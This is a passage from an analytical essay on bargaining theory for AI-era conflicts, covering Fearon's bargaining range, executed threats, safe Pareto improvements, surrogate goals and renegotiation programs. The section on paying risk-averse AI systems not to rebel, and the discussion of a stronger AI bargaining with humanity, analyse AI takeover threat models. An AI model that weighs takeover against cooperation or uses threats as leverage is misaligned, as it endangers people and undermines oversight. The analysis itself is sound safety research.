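Another problem is that an agent may refuse the winning outcome. In Treutlein's example, variance scaling and worst-to-best scaling both recommend a deal that gives one agent 3 more than it would have had without a deal and the other agent 1 less. Peitler and Schlag's bargaining rule avoids this by excluding every outcome that is worse for any party than the disagreement point. Each party's scale then runs from the disagreement point to the best outcome that the others would accept.

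If A and B both get 0 without a deal, this rule excludes T and selects Z. But the set of acceptable outcomes changes from one negotiation to the next, and so do the weights. MacAskill and colleagues show that rescaling for every decision can lead to cycles, in which one option beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. Peitler and Schlag therefore recommend their bargaining rule for single negotiations and a fixed scale over all possible outcomes for public policy, where consistency over time matters more. Someone comparing ways to improve many future bargains is closer to the policymaker's position, so remote disasters would affect the weights again.

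Even in a single negotiation, excluding outcomes below the disagreement point works only if T really is remote. If refusing to settle leads to a conflict worth −90 to A and 0 to B, then T is the disagreement point, A's scale starts at −90, and both the bargaining rule and the Nash solution select Y.

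## How much better than conflict is a settlement?

When the alternative to a settlement is a fight, each party's disagreement point is what it expects from fighting. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) gives an example with two factions. Deep ecologists want to preserve natural ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering, even if this means losing most wild habitats. The two are racing to control the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the winner can impose its values everywhere. Each side values winning at 100 and losing at 0 and has a 50 per cent chance of winning, so its disagreement point is 50.

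The two sides could instead agree that the welfarists will eliminate 60 per cent of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that large animals don't depend on. The welfarists would keep some of every species and replace others with robots or simulations that don't suffer. Tomasik supposes that each side would find this about 60 per cent as good as complete victory, so a deal gives each side 60 for certain rather than the expected 50 from conflict.

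A simplified version shows where the extra 10 comes from. Suppose there are only large animals and insects. For the ecologists, keeping the large animals is worth 60 and keeping the insects is worth 40. The welfarists think most of the suffering is among insects, so for them removing the insects is worth 60 and removing the large animals is worth 40.

| Policy | Ecologists | Welfarists |
|---|---|---|
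| Keep everything | 100 | 0 |
| Keep the large animals and half the insects | 80 | 30 |
| Keep only the large animals | 60 | 60 |
| Keep only half the large animals | 30 | 80 |
| Keep nothing | 0 | 100 |

On a graph with the ecologists' value on one axis and the welfarists' value on the other, these policies form a curve that bulges outwards. The expected results of a fight lie on the straight line between the curve's two ends. For example, if the ecologists had an 80 per cent chance of winning, the ecologists would expect 80 and the welfarists 20. A settlement that keeps the large animals and half the insects gives them 80 and 30, so the welfarists gain 10 and the ecologists lose nothing.

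The bulge disappears if the two sides have the same priorities. If removing the large animals were worth 60 to the welfarists and removing the insects 40, every policy would give the two sides a total of 100. A settlement could then benefit them only by sparing them the losses from fighting.

### Returns to resources

Two parties that want exactly the same resources can also gain from a settlement, depending on their returns to resources. Suppose an agent has a 50 per cent chance of winning a whole stock and otherwise gets nothing. If the whole stock has a utility of 1, fighting has an expected utility of 0.5. The agent will accept any share that is worth more than that to it. Ignoring the costs of fighting for now, the smallest share it will accept is:

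| Utility of a share *s* | Smallest acceptable share | Utility of half the stock |
|---|---|---|
| √*s* (diminishing returns) | 25% | 0.71 |
| *s* (linear returns) | 50% | 0.50 |
| *s*² (increasing returns) | 71% | 0.25 |

Two agents with square-root utility need only half the stock between them to do as well as they would by fighting, which leaves the other half to bargain over. An equal split gives each a utility of 0.71, which is 41 per cent better than fighting. Two agents with linear utility gain nothing from an equal split, and any other split makes one of them worse off than fighting.

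Two agents with quadratic utility would need 141 per cent of the stock between them, so no division satisfies both. They could toss a coin for all of it instead, which is better for both than fighting if fighting uses up or destroys anything they value. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, mentions that Mafia bosses apparently avoided costly wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts. An agent with quadratic utility could also settle with one whose returns diminish by dividing the stock, because the first needs 71 per cent and the second needs 25 per cent, which leaves 4 per cent over.

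Tomasik's example of increasing returns is an agent that wants to build one huge, happy brain and thinks the brain's value grows with the square of its size. Half the matter in the universe would give this agent only a quarter of the value, so it would rather take a 50 per cent chance of getting everything. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare but advises caution about the possibility.

### Paying an AI system not to rebel

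Developers might be able to influence an AI system's returns to resources. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, argues that they should train AI systems to be risk-averse, meaning that a system values extra money or computing power less the more it already has. If such a system turned out to have goals its developers didn't intend, they could pay it not to rebel.

An AI system with linear utility, and so no risk aversion, would cooperate only in return for more than half the universe if it had a 50 per cent chance of taking over all of it. It might not believe such an offer, and receiving that share could help it seize the rest.

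Forethought compares this with a system whose utility from a wealth of *w* dollars is:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

For this system, $100 is worth 0.63 and $394 is worth 0.98. Since the utility never goes above 1, owning the universe is hardly better than having $394. Suppose the system has a 50 per cent chance of a successful takeover and would end up with nothing if it failed. It also thinks there is only a 51 per cent chance that humans will pay what they promise. It cooperates for a payment of *x* dollars if:

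0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

This is true if *x* is at least about $394. If the system were certain of getting the money, about $70 would be enough. The $394 is the value today of all its future payments. Forethought calculates that this comes to about 10 cents a day if the system discounts future payments at 10 per cent a year.

Paying the system would still be affordable if it were much less risk-averse. Replacing 0.01 with 0.000001 in the formula raises the payment to about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day. Forethought expects a day's work by a superintelligent system to be worth much more than that.

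Payment fails if the system thinks takeover is more likely to succeed than humans are to pay. For example, if it gives takeover a 95 per cent chance of success and humans a 90 per cent chance of paying, no sum is large enough, because even an unlimited payment would have an expected utility of only 0.9. Forethought therefore recommends making such deals with AI systems that are not yet powerful enough to be so confident of takeover.

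Too much risk aversion could also cause trouble. A system that cared almost entirely about avoiding the worst result would prefer a 99 per cent chance of stealing $10 to a 51 per cent chance of getting $394 by cooperating. Forethought is cautiously optimistic that training can produce a suitable level of risk aversion, because a wide range of levels would work and risk aversion is easy to reward accurately. But it considers current training methods imprecise, and the risk aversion would have to hold when the system has a real chance of taking over.

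### When one side is stronger

Suppose A would win a conflict with probability 0.7, and each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting. If both have linear utility, A expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from fighting and B expects 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Both sides therefore do better than fighting under any settlement that gives A between 0.6 and 0.8 of the prize. B gets the rest, between 0.2 and 0.4, so even its best settlement gives it far less than it would have if it controlled everything.

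Fearon, a political scientist, used this model to ask why states go to war even though there are usually settlements both would prefer. He called the set of these settlements the bargaining range, and credited the basic idea to an earlier paper by James Morrow. If A wins with probability *p* and the costs of fighting are c_A for A and c_B for B, a settlement in this range gives A a share between *p* − c_A and *p* + c_B.

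In Fearon's example, two people can divide $100 if they agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with a 50 per cent chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so any split that gives each more than $30 is better for both than fighting.

The width of the range is the sum of the two costs. With linear utility, A and B can gain only the costs they avoid by settling, and they have to share that gain. Fearon measures these costs relative to the value of winning, so the range gets narrower as the prize gets larger. Suppose a conflict would destroy 10 units of resources on each side. If the prize is 100 units, each side loses 0.1 of it, as in the example. If the prize is 10,000 units, each loses 0.001, and A's share has to be between 0.699 and 0.701. So AI systems with linear utility competing for an enormous prize may gain little from settling, relative to what is at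 stake.

Diminishing returns make the range much wider. If A and B have square-root utility and fighting reduces each one's utility by 0.1, A will accept as little as 36 per cent of the stock and B as little as 4 per cent, so A's share could be anything between 36 and 96 per cent.

The model doesn't determine which settlement in the range the parties will choose. With linear utility and equal costs, the Nash solution gives A 0.7 and B 0.3, the same as their chances of winning. Tomasik also expects compromises to roughly follow these chances, and accepts that this means "might makes right". But if a conflict would cost B 0.2 instead of 0.1, the Nash solution gives A 0.75 and B 0.25. B gets less because conflict would hurt it more, even though its chance of winning is the same.

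A side that expects to grow stronger may prefer to wait to settle. Tomasik compares this to a start-up deciding whether to sell early. In 2010 Groupon turned down Google's offer of $5.75 billion, and two years later Groupon's stock market value was below that.

Waiting can also make a deal impossible. Suppose two AI systems with square-root utility don't know which of them will end up in control, and each has a 50 per cent chance. If they agree now to share everything equally, each gets a utility of 0.71 instead of an expected 0.5. Once one system knows it will win at no cost, it can expect a utility of 1 without a deal, and the other has nothing to offer. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some mutually beneficial deals depend on this kind of shared uncertainty, so delaying them until people know more could lose a lot of value. But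 an early deal is only worth making if the eventual winner will keep its promise.

### What could humans get from a stronger AI?

Some people expect AI systems with different goals from ours to trade with us rather than fight. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a collection of short online posts, Barnett doubts that any single AI system will be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He expects AI systems to campaign for legal rights, take jobs and exchange their work for property. Specialisation and large-scale production create new wealth, so humans could be better off even if the systems don't share human values. Barnett compares AI systems to genetically engineered people, who might become smarter than everyone else but would probably still work within existing institutions.

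In terms of Fearon's model, Barnett is describing AI systems that are far from certain to win a conflict and would lose a lot by starting one. Cooperation also increases the total the two sides can divide. Fearon's argument doesn't require them to care about each other, so a difference in values is not enough to cause a war.

Barnett's critics can accept that a stronger AI system would negotiate and still expect the terms to be terrible for humans. If A is the AI system and B is humanity, the most that humans can get is 1 − *p* + c_A. If the system is sure to win, *p* is 1, and humans can't get a larger share than the system would lose by fighting. If it would lose 0.01 per cent of everything it wants by fighting, it would rather fight than give humans more than that. The harm that a war would do to humans makes them willing to accept less, but doesn't raise this limit.

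A tiny share of a galaxy would be immense wealth, but humans have to live on Earth first. Even at the population density of Bangladesh, about 1,300 people per square kilometre, the world's population would occupy about 4 per cent of all land. Humans might need this land just when an expanding AI system has the most use for it.

How much humans can get therefore depends partly on how much a delay would matter to the AI system. Suppose its industry doubles every year, and leaving humans enough to live on means that it starts with 5 per cent less. If it must stop growing at a fixed date, it also ends up with 5 per cent less, so it would rather fight if it would lose only 1 per cent in a war. But if it can keep growing until it reaches the same size, the concession delays it by about 27 days, which might matter very little to a patient system with billions of years ahead of it.

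Humans could try to get better settlement terms by making war more damaging to the AI system, for example by preparing to destroy resources it needs. This would work less well once the system had spread to many places, and making threats is itself dangerous.

A more hopeful argument is that living humans would be useful to an AI system. Thompson (2025) uses a simple economic model to study a system that is much more powerful than humans and wants their resources. If humans can flee to a rival system, competition limits how much it takes. If there is only one system, it still has a reason not to ruin people whose future output it can tax. If it has no long-term interest in them, they can withhold future output unless it trades with them instead of stealing. Humans fare worse in each successive case, but none ends in total plunder. All three arguments are weaker if AI systems can soon produce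 everything they want more cheaply without human help.

Barnett and his critics therefore disagree mostly about the facts that go into the model. Barnett's case is stronger if many AI systems depend on the same laws and markets, because attacking humans could then disrupt the systems' dealings with each other. It is weaker if one system, or a united group, can win with few losses and has no further use for people. An exchange between Barnett and Wei Dai helped inspire *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, which argues that the usual obstacles to a peaceful deal are especially likely between humans and AI.

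Even a deal that is much better than losing a war may leave humans worse off than they are today. The relevant comparison is with not building the AI system if somebody is still deciding whether to build it, and with war if the system already exists and humans can't stop it.

### When both sides value resources linearly

Great wealth could make linear values more important. Most people need only so much food and shelter, so if they became a million times richer, they would spend most of the extra on aims whose returns diminish slowly or not at all. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that these aims need not be altruistic, since somebody might want to own as many galaxies as possible. The timing of a bargain matters because many people today might get most of what they want from a modest share, but once they are very rich, they may value each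 additional galaxy as much as the last.

Agents with linear values can still gain by trading if they want different things. For example, one might want rocky planets near a star to live on while another has no use for them, or one might want resources soon while another doesn't mind waiting. Trade also brings large gains if only one side has linear values. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that most people want a pleasant future of a familiar kind, while a small group wants as much total well-being as possible. If the majority gets the Milky Way and the small group gets every other galaxy within reach, both have nearly everything they want.

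The difficult case is two agents with linear values that want to use the same resources in different ways. Suppose each agent controls one galaxy and gets a value of 1 from devoting all of it to its favourite use. A trade helps both only if they both highly value some other use, a hybrid good. If the hybrid is worth a fraction *h* of each agent's favourite use, devoting both galaxies to it gives each agent 2*h*, which is better than 1 only if *h* is above one half.

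Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of one group that cares only about bliss and another that cares mainly about wisdom. The two groups could fill both galaxies with beings who are blissful and wise. If each group found this 80 per cent as good as its own ideal, each would get 1.6 instead of 1. But even a perfect hybrid good could only double what each side has. A hundredfold gain would require a good that is nearly ideal for 100 different sets of values.

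Hybrid goods may also become harder to find as technology improves. Today, people who care about pleasure and people who care about satisfying preferences both want to cure diseases. With much more advanced technology, the first group might create permanently blissful beings with hardly any preferences, which the second group would find nearly worthless. So the groups' present agreement about what is good may be poor evidence that they could later share the same resources.

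Similar values don't necessarily make a deal easier. In another of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, Annie and Bob both care about worship but worship different gods, and Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob can't worship both gods in a single act, so each probably has more to gain from a deal with Claudia than from a deal with the other.

### Goods that many agents value a little

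Agents with linear values can gain a lot from a settlement if many of them share a minor aim. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a million people who each own a distant galaxy and can fill it with either simulations of themselves or flourishing civilisations. Each person values simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as the civilisations, and doesn't care about simulations of anyone else.

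If a galaxy full of civilisations is worth 1 to each person, then a galaxy full of simulations of themselves is worth 1,000. Without an agreement, each person chooses the simulations and gets 1,000. If they all agree to create civilisations instead, each gets 1 from every galaxy, or 1,000,000 in total, which is a thousand times better by their own values.

If there are *N* people and each values their private good *k* times as much as the shared one, the agreement multiplies what each person gets by *N*/*k*. Everyone gains if *k* is below *N*, a condition that is much easier to meet with a million people than with two. Forethought therefore favours distributing power widely, provided that people can still coordinate.

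Coordination is hard because everyone is tempted to break the agreement. A person who keeps their own galaxy for simulations while the others create civilisations gets 1,000 + 999,999 = 1,000,999, slightly more than they would get by cooperating. If everyone does this, each person gets 1,000 again.

Governments solve similar problems by taxing people. Forethought looked for voluntary contracts that would work as well, and found it surprisingly hard to prevent free-riding. With advanced technology, some people might change their values so that they no longer want the shared good and have no reason to pay for it.

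The size of the gain also depends on the assumption of linear values. Some people spend a fixed fraction of their income on each kind of good, whatever the price, so they wouldn't spend more on the shared good if an agreement made it much cheaper. A goal that everyone shares could also be worthless or bad by the modeller's values. A few AI systems bargaining with each other would probably gain little from this kind of agreement unless their shared aims were nearly as important to them as their private ones.

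### Choosing the best-case utility

U_B is usually less than the utility of a future that agents with the modeller's values control completely, because the other parties have to accept the settlement too.

Suppose the modeller has the same values as B in the unequal conflict, where A wins with probability 0.7 and fighting costs each side 0.1 in utility. B expects 0.2 from fighting, whatever its returns to resources. Its best settlement gives A just enough to prefer it to fighting:

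| A's utility | B's utility | B's largest share | U_B, if controlling everything is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear | 40% | 0.40 |
| Linear | Square root | 40% | 0.63 |
| Square root | Linear | 64% | 0.64 |
| Square root | Square root | 64% | 0.80 |
| Quadratic | Linear | 23% | 0.23 |

A modeller needs to estimate how strong each side is and how quickly its returns diminish. A side's gain from settling depends as much on the other side's returns as on its own. If A has quadratic utility, for example, even B's best settlement is barely better for B than fighting.

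The choice can determine whether expected utility is positive or negative. With a settlement rate of 60 per cent and a worst case of −50, a best case of 100 gave an expected utility of 40. But if 100 is the value of B controlling everything, and both sides have linear utility, the best settlement is worth 40. Expected utility then falls to 4, and the break-even settlement rate rises from 33 to 56 per cent.

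If 0.6 is instead the share of interactions that settle on any terms, and a typical settlement follows the Nash solution, each settlement is worth only 30 and expected utility is −2.

The modeller may not know whether agents who share their values will be the stronger or the weaker side. If the two are equally likely and utility is linear, the best settlement is worth 80 when those agents are stronger and 40 when they are weaker, so U_B is 60. Hybrid goods or shared aims could raise U_B above 60, but the modeller should identify a particular good before adding anything for them.

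Barnett thinks satisfying an AI system's preferences can be good in itself, and a modeller who agrees will choose a higher U_B. A modeller who gives A's success half the weight of B's would value B's best settlement at 40 + 0.5 × 60 = 70, although B gets only 40 per cent of the resources.

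## How bad can failed bargaining be, and can the floor be raised?

When bargaining fails, the parties may walk away or fight, or one of them may carry out a threat. These outcomes can differ enormously in value, so the worst-case utility, U_¬B, depends on which one the modeller assumes.

If the parties walk away, they lose only what a deal would have brought them. In the data centre example, neither AI system ends up worse off than before. Fighting also destroys things. The winner still gets something, but both sides can lose more in a war than the prize is worth.

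An executed threat is harm done because somebody refused a demand. It can be much worse than a war of the same size, because a party making a threat will look for whatever the other party minds most. Forethought's essay on moral compromise gives the example of Bob, who cares a lot about animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob hands over resources. If he refuses, the animals suffer. If he gives in, Alice spends the resources on things he finds worthless. Either way, he would probably have preferred a world without Alice. Threatening a specific harm like this usually puts more pressure on Bob, for the same resources, than threatening to destroy something he likes.

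Executed threats could account for most of the average loss when bargaining fails, even if they are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90 per cent of failures end with the parties walking away at a value of 0, 9 per cent end in a conflict worth −50, and 1 per cent end in an executed threat worth −1,000. The average failure is then worth −14.5, with executed threats contributing −10. If 60 per cent of negotiations settle at the best-case value of 100, expected utility is 54.2. A modeller who gives every failure the value of the worst one gets −340.

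### How much harm could executed threats do?

Suppose executed threats use 1 per cent of all resources and everything else goes to good ends. Forethought calculates that if harms and benefits weigh equally, even the worst threats reduce the value of the future by only 2 percentage points. One point is the good those resources would have done, and the other is the harm they do instead. But if harms weigh 100 times as much as benefits, the same 1 per cent makes the future worse than nothing.

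More generally, if threats use a share *s* of resources and harms weigh *w* times as much as benefits, the future is worth 1 − *s* − *ws* of what it could have been:

| Weight of harms (*w*) | Value if threats use 1% of resources | Share at which the value falls to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 50% |
| 10 | 89% | 9.1% |
| 100 | −1% | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | −901% | 0.1% |

Even somebody who cares equally about pleasure and pain may give suffering a high weight, if they find that the same resources can produce much more intense pain than pleasure.

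It also matters whether there is a limit to how good the future can be. Suppose there are 1,000 galaxies, and ten flourishing ones are enough to reach the highest possible value, 100. Executed threats make ten galaxies bad. If we subtract the bad galaxies from the good ones before applying the limit, 980 remain, so the future is still worth 100. If we count goods and bads separately, the 990 good galaxies are worth 100 and the ten bad ones might be worth −100, for a total of zero. If there is no limit to how bad things can get, 50 bad galaxies would bring the total to −400.

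Forethought therefore expects a future with some executed threats to be mostly great only on views that set an upper limit on value, add goods and bads together before applying that limit, and don't give harms much more weight. On views without an upper limit, the prospects are uncertain even if harms get no extra weight, because groups with different aims compete for the same resources. Since most of the views it considers are sensitive to executed threats, Forethought recommends trying hard to prevent them, even if that requires considerable sacrifice.

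These conclusions assume that executed threats will use a small but meaningful share of resources. Forethought doesn't estimate that share and says it hasn't looked into the subject closely. Little public writing on threats exists, partly because researchers worry that spreading ideas about them could make them more likely. Existing blackmail laws don't cover every threat that could destroy something of value, and Forethought is unsure whether groups with very different values would all accept a legal system that did.

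Threats can also do damage when nobody carries them out. People with good values may be less willing to threaten others, and could lose most of their resources to those who are more willing. In the two-outcome model, giving in to a threat counts as a settlement, so a high settlement rate could hide this loss.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Agents could try to make failure less harmful without first agreeing on how to divide the prize. For example, two states that would otherwise fight over a territory could hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting it as war would, without the harm of fighting. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton use this example of a safe Pareto improvement in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that guarantees every party is at least as well off as under the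 default. The guarantee holds whatever strategies the parties would have used by default, though a state can still be unlucky in the lottery.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, introduced the idea for people who let representatives act for them. Normally, each person would tell their representative to do as well as possible by that person's preferences. They asked whether everyone could do better by jointly giving different instructions, such as to consider only some of the available strategies or to value outcomes differently from the people they represent.

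An ordinary agreement may fail because the parties disagree about what would happen without it. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can dare or swerve. A driver who dares while the other swerves gets 5, and the other gets 1. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would give each an expected 3. If each driver expects the other to swerve without an agreement, each expects to get 5 by daring, so neither will accept the coin toss.

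Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, avoid this problem by replacing the game with a better one that has the same structure. The drivers write "dare" or "swerve" on pieces of paper, having already committed to what they will do for each combination:

| What the drivers write | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the new game |
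|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 and −9 | −2 and −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1 and 5 | 3 and 5 |
| Both swerve | 3 and 3 | 4 and 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This preserves how strongly each driver prefers daring or swerving, so the drivers should choose as they would have in the original game. Neither does worse than in that game, whatever they choose. The improvement is possible because the second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0. The second driver would never concede alone, but the two can commit to using this option and sharing the gain.

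In the new game, the drivers still receive a penalty if both dare. Removing it completely would make daring more attractive, and the drivers might no longer choose as they did before.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also suggest involving an outsider. In a version of Chicken where every outcome except a crash has a total value of 6, the drivers commit never to crash. If both write "dare", they instead pay the outsider 24 between them, which leaves each with −9, the same as in a crash. In return, the outsider pays them a fixed amount in advance. If each driver dares with a probability of one sixth, the outsider breaks even on average by paying 24 × 1/36, or about 0.67. The drivers gain only a little, because losing the money is as bad for them as crashing, but the arrangement could be a great improvement for a modeller who cares about the physical damage, because the crash never happens.

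However, there may be several safe improvements, and the parties may disagree about which to use. As Macé and colleagues point out, one state might insist on a lottery that reflects its military strength while the other insists on equal chances, and they could then go to war after all. In tests on random two-player games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments between the players made safe improvements more common but generally harder to agree on, because payments let one player gain at the other's expense.

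Enforcement is another difficulty. If I say that my representative has adopted different preferences, you need to see how it makes decisions before you can believe me. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, therefore study promises that others can check afterwards from what the parties did. Courts or the parties' concern for their reputations could enforce such promises.

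### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is one that an agent adopts so that other agents will threaten it instead of something the agent originally cared about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the next year.

Suppose Alice's AI system adopts the goal of preventing platinum spheres exactly 42.82 centimetres wide, and treats a threat to make one as seriously as a threat to hurt people. If making a sphere is no more expensive or difficult for Bob than hurting people, he has no reason to threaten people instead. If Alice's system then refuses his demand and Bob carries out his threat, he makes a harmless piece of metal.

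The new goal should not change how readily the system gives in. If it gave in more often, it would lose more resources and might attract more threats. If it took threats against the spheres less seriously, Bob would do better to threaten people again. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* therefore acknowledges that a surrogate goal doesn't stop extortion. Alice may still lose resources to Bob, which may make him more powerful. In the two-outcome model, a surrogate goal mainly raises U_¬B. If one failure in 100 is an executed threat worth −1,000, as in the earlier example, deflecting all of these threats would raise the average value of a failure from −14.5 to −4.5.

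Private information could prevent this. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* notes that the two sides usually won't know exactly how attractive each threat is to the other. Alice may choose a goal that would take Bob too many resources to threaten, or Bob may not believe that her system really cares about spheres. DiGiovanni suggests that developers might give an AI system a surrogate goal by further training, or that a system might hand over its bargaining to a successor that has one. Interpretability tools, which researchers use to study how an AI system works internally, might help others verify the goal.

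### The Costly War game

Macé and colleagues use a game called Costly War to show how agents might avoid the worst failures without agreeing on a fair division. Two nations, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a territory worth 100, which they can divide however they like. If they fail to agree, they fight a war, and each has an expected payoff of −50.

The loss of 50 must be net of any territory a nation might win. If each nation also expected to win half the territory, war would be worth 50 − 50 = 0 to each, the same as letting the other nation take everything.

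Each nation commits to a strategy before it knows the other's. Let *p* be the probability that Bobbesia gives in if Aliceland demands the whole territory. Aliceland then expects:

100*p* − 50(1 − *p*) = 150*p* − 50

If two nations dispute a territory worth 100 to each, and war is worth −50 to each, demanding everything has a higher expected payoff than taking half when the chance *p* that the other gives in is above two thirds. If each nation thinks the other has an 80 per cent chance of giving in, each expects 70 from demanding everything. Both make the demand, neither gives in, and they go to war.

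The worst result Aliceland and Bobbesia should have to accept is the Pareto meet minimum, which gives each party the lowest payoff it could receive in any Pareto-efficient outcome. Here, the Pareto-efficient outcomes are all the ways of dividing the whole territory, from 100 for Aliceland and 0 for Bobbesia to the reverse. Each nation's lowest payoff is 0, so the Pareto meet minimum is 0 for both.

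No way of dividing the territory gives both nations 0, but leaving it alone does. That would waste the territory and avoid a war. In this game, guaranteeing the Pareto meet minimum therefore makes a failed bargain no worse than leaving the territory alone.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) proves the general result and illustrates it with a milder game in which two AI assistants arrange a meeting. One time slot gives payoffs of 3 and 1, another gives 1 and 3, and a third gives 1 and 1. If the assistants choose different slots, they don't meet and both get 0. The Pareto meet minimum is 1 for each, which they can reach by falling back on the third slot.

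The guarantee helps only if failure would be worse than the Pareto meet minimum. In Fearon's $100 example, fighting is worth $30 to each person and the worst efficient outcome is worth $0, so the guarantee changes nothing. The guarantee matters most for disasters that both sides would do anything to avoid, such as a nuclear war. It can also rule out an executed threat that is worse for the victim than giving in completely. But if the threatener enjoys carrying out the threat, the result may be Pareto-efficient, and then the guarantee doesn't protect the victim from it.

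### How renegotiation programs work

DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that each party submits a computer program to bargain for it, and that each program can read the other's code. A renegotiation program contains an ordinary bargaining strategy, called its default, and a procedure for replacing bad outcomes:

1. Check whether the other program also renegotiates. If it doesn't, follow the default.
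2. Work out what would happen if both programs followed their defaults.
3. If the result is inefficient, list outcomes that would be at least as good for both parties and that this program would accept instead.
4. If the two lists overlap, choose an efficient outcome from the overlap, using a rule that both programs share. If they don't overlap, keep the default outcome.

Each program proposes a list of outcomes because the programs might never agree if each could propose only one. Each program's list can also depend on how the other program chooses its own. Otherwise, Aliceland might have to offer the same concession to an opponent that would have given in as to one that would have fought.

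Suppose both defaults demand everything and the lists have nothing in common. To guarantee the floor, Aliceland's program adds to its list all outcomes that give Bobbesia 0 and Aliceland anything from 0 to 100. Bobbesia's program adds to its own list all outcomes that give Aliceland 0 and Bobbesia anything from 0 to 100. The only outcome on both lists is then 0 for each, so that outcome replaces the war.

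These additions don't seem to make Aliceland worse off. If Bobbesia would have fought, Aliceland gets at least 0 instead of −50. If Bobbesia would have let Aliceland have everything, Aliceland's program has no concession to add, and Aliceland still gets 100. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that each party should therefore be willing to extend its list this way, without any prior agreement about what is fair. If both do so, each gets at least its Pareto meet minimum.

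### Why the guarantee stops there

Once war is ruled out, the nations have a territory worth 100 to divide. Aliceland could offer Bobbesia 20 and keep 80, but this might be a mistake. If Aliceland thinks there is a 90 per cent chance of Bobbesia letting it have the whole territory, it expects 90 from demanding everything and at most 80 from making the offer. If Bobbesia reasons the same way, both demand everything and both get 0.

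DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that more rounds of renegotiation don't guarantee a much better outcome, even if the programs must improve the outcome for both parties in every round. Each party may expect the other to concede nearly everything in the last round, and therefore offer only tiny improvements until then. For some beliefs, the parties finish arbitrarily close to the Pareto meet minimum, however many rounds there are. Parties with other beliefs could do much better.

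### The assumptions and a flaw in the argument

The guarantee relies on several strong assumptions:

- The parties choose their programs independently, so neither can commit first and force the other to respond.
- Each party can read the other's program and be certain that the other will follow it.
- Everyone knows how much each party values each outcome.
- If several outcomes are on both lists, adding options that are at least as good for everyone never leads the programs to choose something worse for anyone.
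- Each party believes that the other won't punish it for using a renegotiation program or for adding the outcomes that guarantee the floor.

Macé and colleagues expect the result to also hold for agents with private information, if the agents can reveal it through conditional commitments. In a more recent model of bargaining, DiGiovanni no longer assumes that agents commit simultaneously, maximise expected utility or can make such complex commitments, though he still considers the 2024 result important.

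The assumption that Bobbesia won't punish Aliceland has turned out to be a serious problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues argued that Bobbesia would have no reason to, because the added outcomes never give it a better result at Aliceland's expense. Lukas Finnveden, commenting on their work, pointed out that this doesn't follow if Bobbesia can change its strategy.

In Costly War, Bobbesia might originally let Aliceland have everything because 0 is better than the −50 it would get from war. Suppose Bobbesia then learns that Aliceland's program will replace any war with an outcome worth 0 to Bobbesia. Refusing Aliceland's demand is now no worse than accepting it, and Bobbesia might get more. So Bobbesia refuses, and Aliceland may get 0 instead of 100 because it offered the safer fallback.

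The proposed fix is to make the fallback conditional. Aliceland's program would add the extra outcomes only if Bobbesia's program didn't bargain harder because of them. Bobbesia would then gain nothing by bargaining harder. DiGiovanni and his co-authors thought this was promising but weren't very confident that it would work.

Nobody appears to have published a repaired proof yet. In July 2026, the repair was only a plan, and the three now called their assumptions about beliefs "arguably strong" instead of mild. The procedure still works if both parties use it, but it remains unproven that each would choose it out of self-interest.

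### What a higher floor is worth

In the running example, the best case is worth 100, the worst case is worth −50 and the settlement rate is 0.6. Suppose every failure is a war like the one between Aliceland and Bobbesia, and the modeller shares one nation's values. Replacing −50 with 0 raises expected utility from 40 to 60:

U = 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60

To get the same increase by making agreement more common, the settlement rate would have to rise by 20/150, or about 13 percentage points.

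| Situation | b | U_¬B | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.60 | −50 | 40 |
| Higher floor for all failures | 0.60 | 0 | 60 |
| Higher floor for half of failures | 0.60 | −25 | 50 |
| More settlements instead | 0.73 | −50 | 60 |
| Higher floor, but fewer settlements | 0.50 | 0 | 50 |
| Higher floor, but far fewer settlements | 0.40 | 0 | 40 |

The last two rows show what could happen if agents bargain harder because failure is less dangerous, as in Finnveden's objection. Expected utility would still rise as long as the settlement rate stayed above 40 per cent. The risk of fewer settlements is a good reason to prefer methods that leave the incentives to settle unchanged, such as the new version of Chicken, even if they raise the floor less.

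The floor could also be below 0. If the other side would use all the resources for something the modeller considers bad, the worst efficient outcome might be worth −20. Guaranteeing that floor would raise expected utility only to 52.

The potential gain is much larger if failures are worse. With a worst case of −1,000, raising the floor to 0 would increase expected utility from −340 to 60, the same gain as raising the settlement rate from 60 to about 96 per cent. But if the parties would only have walked away, with a value of 0, this kind of guarantee would add nothing.

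## Why would capable AI systems fail to agree?
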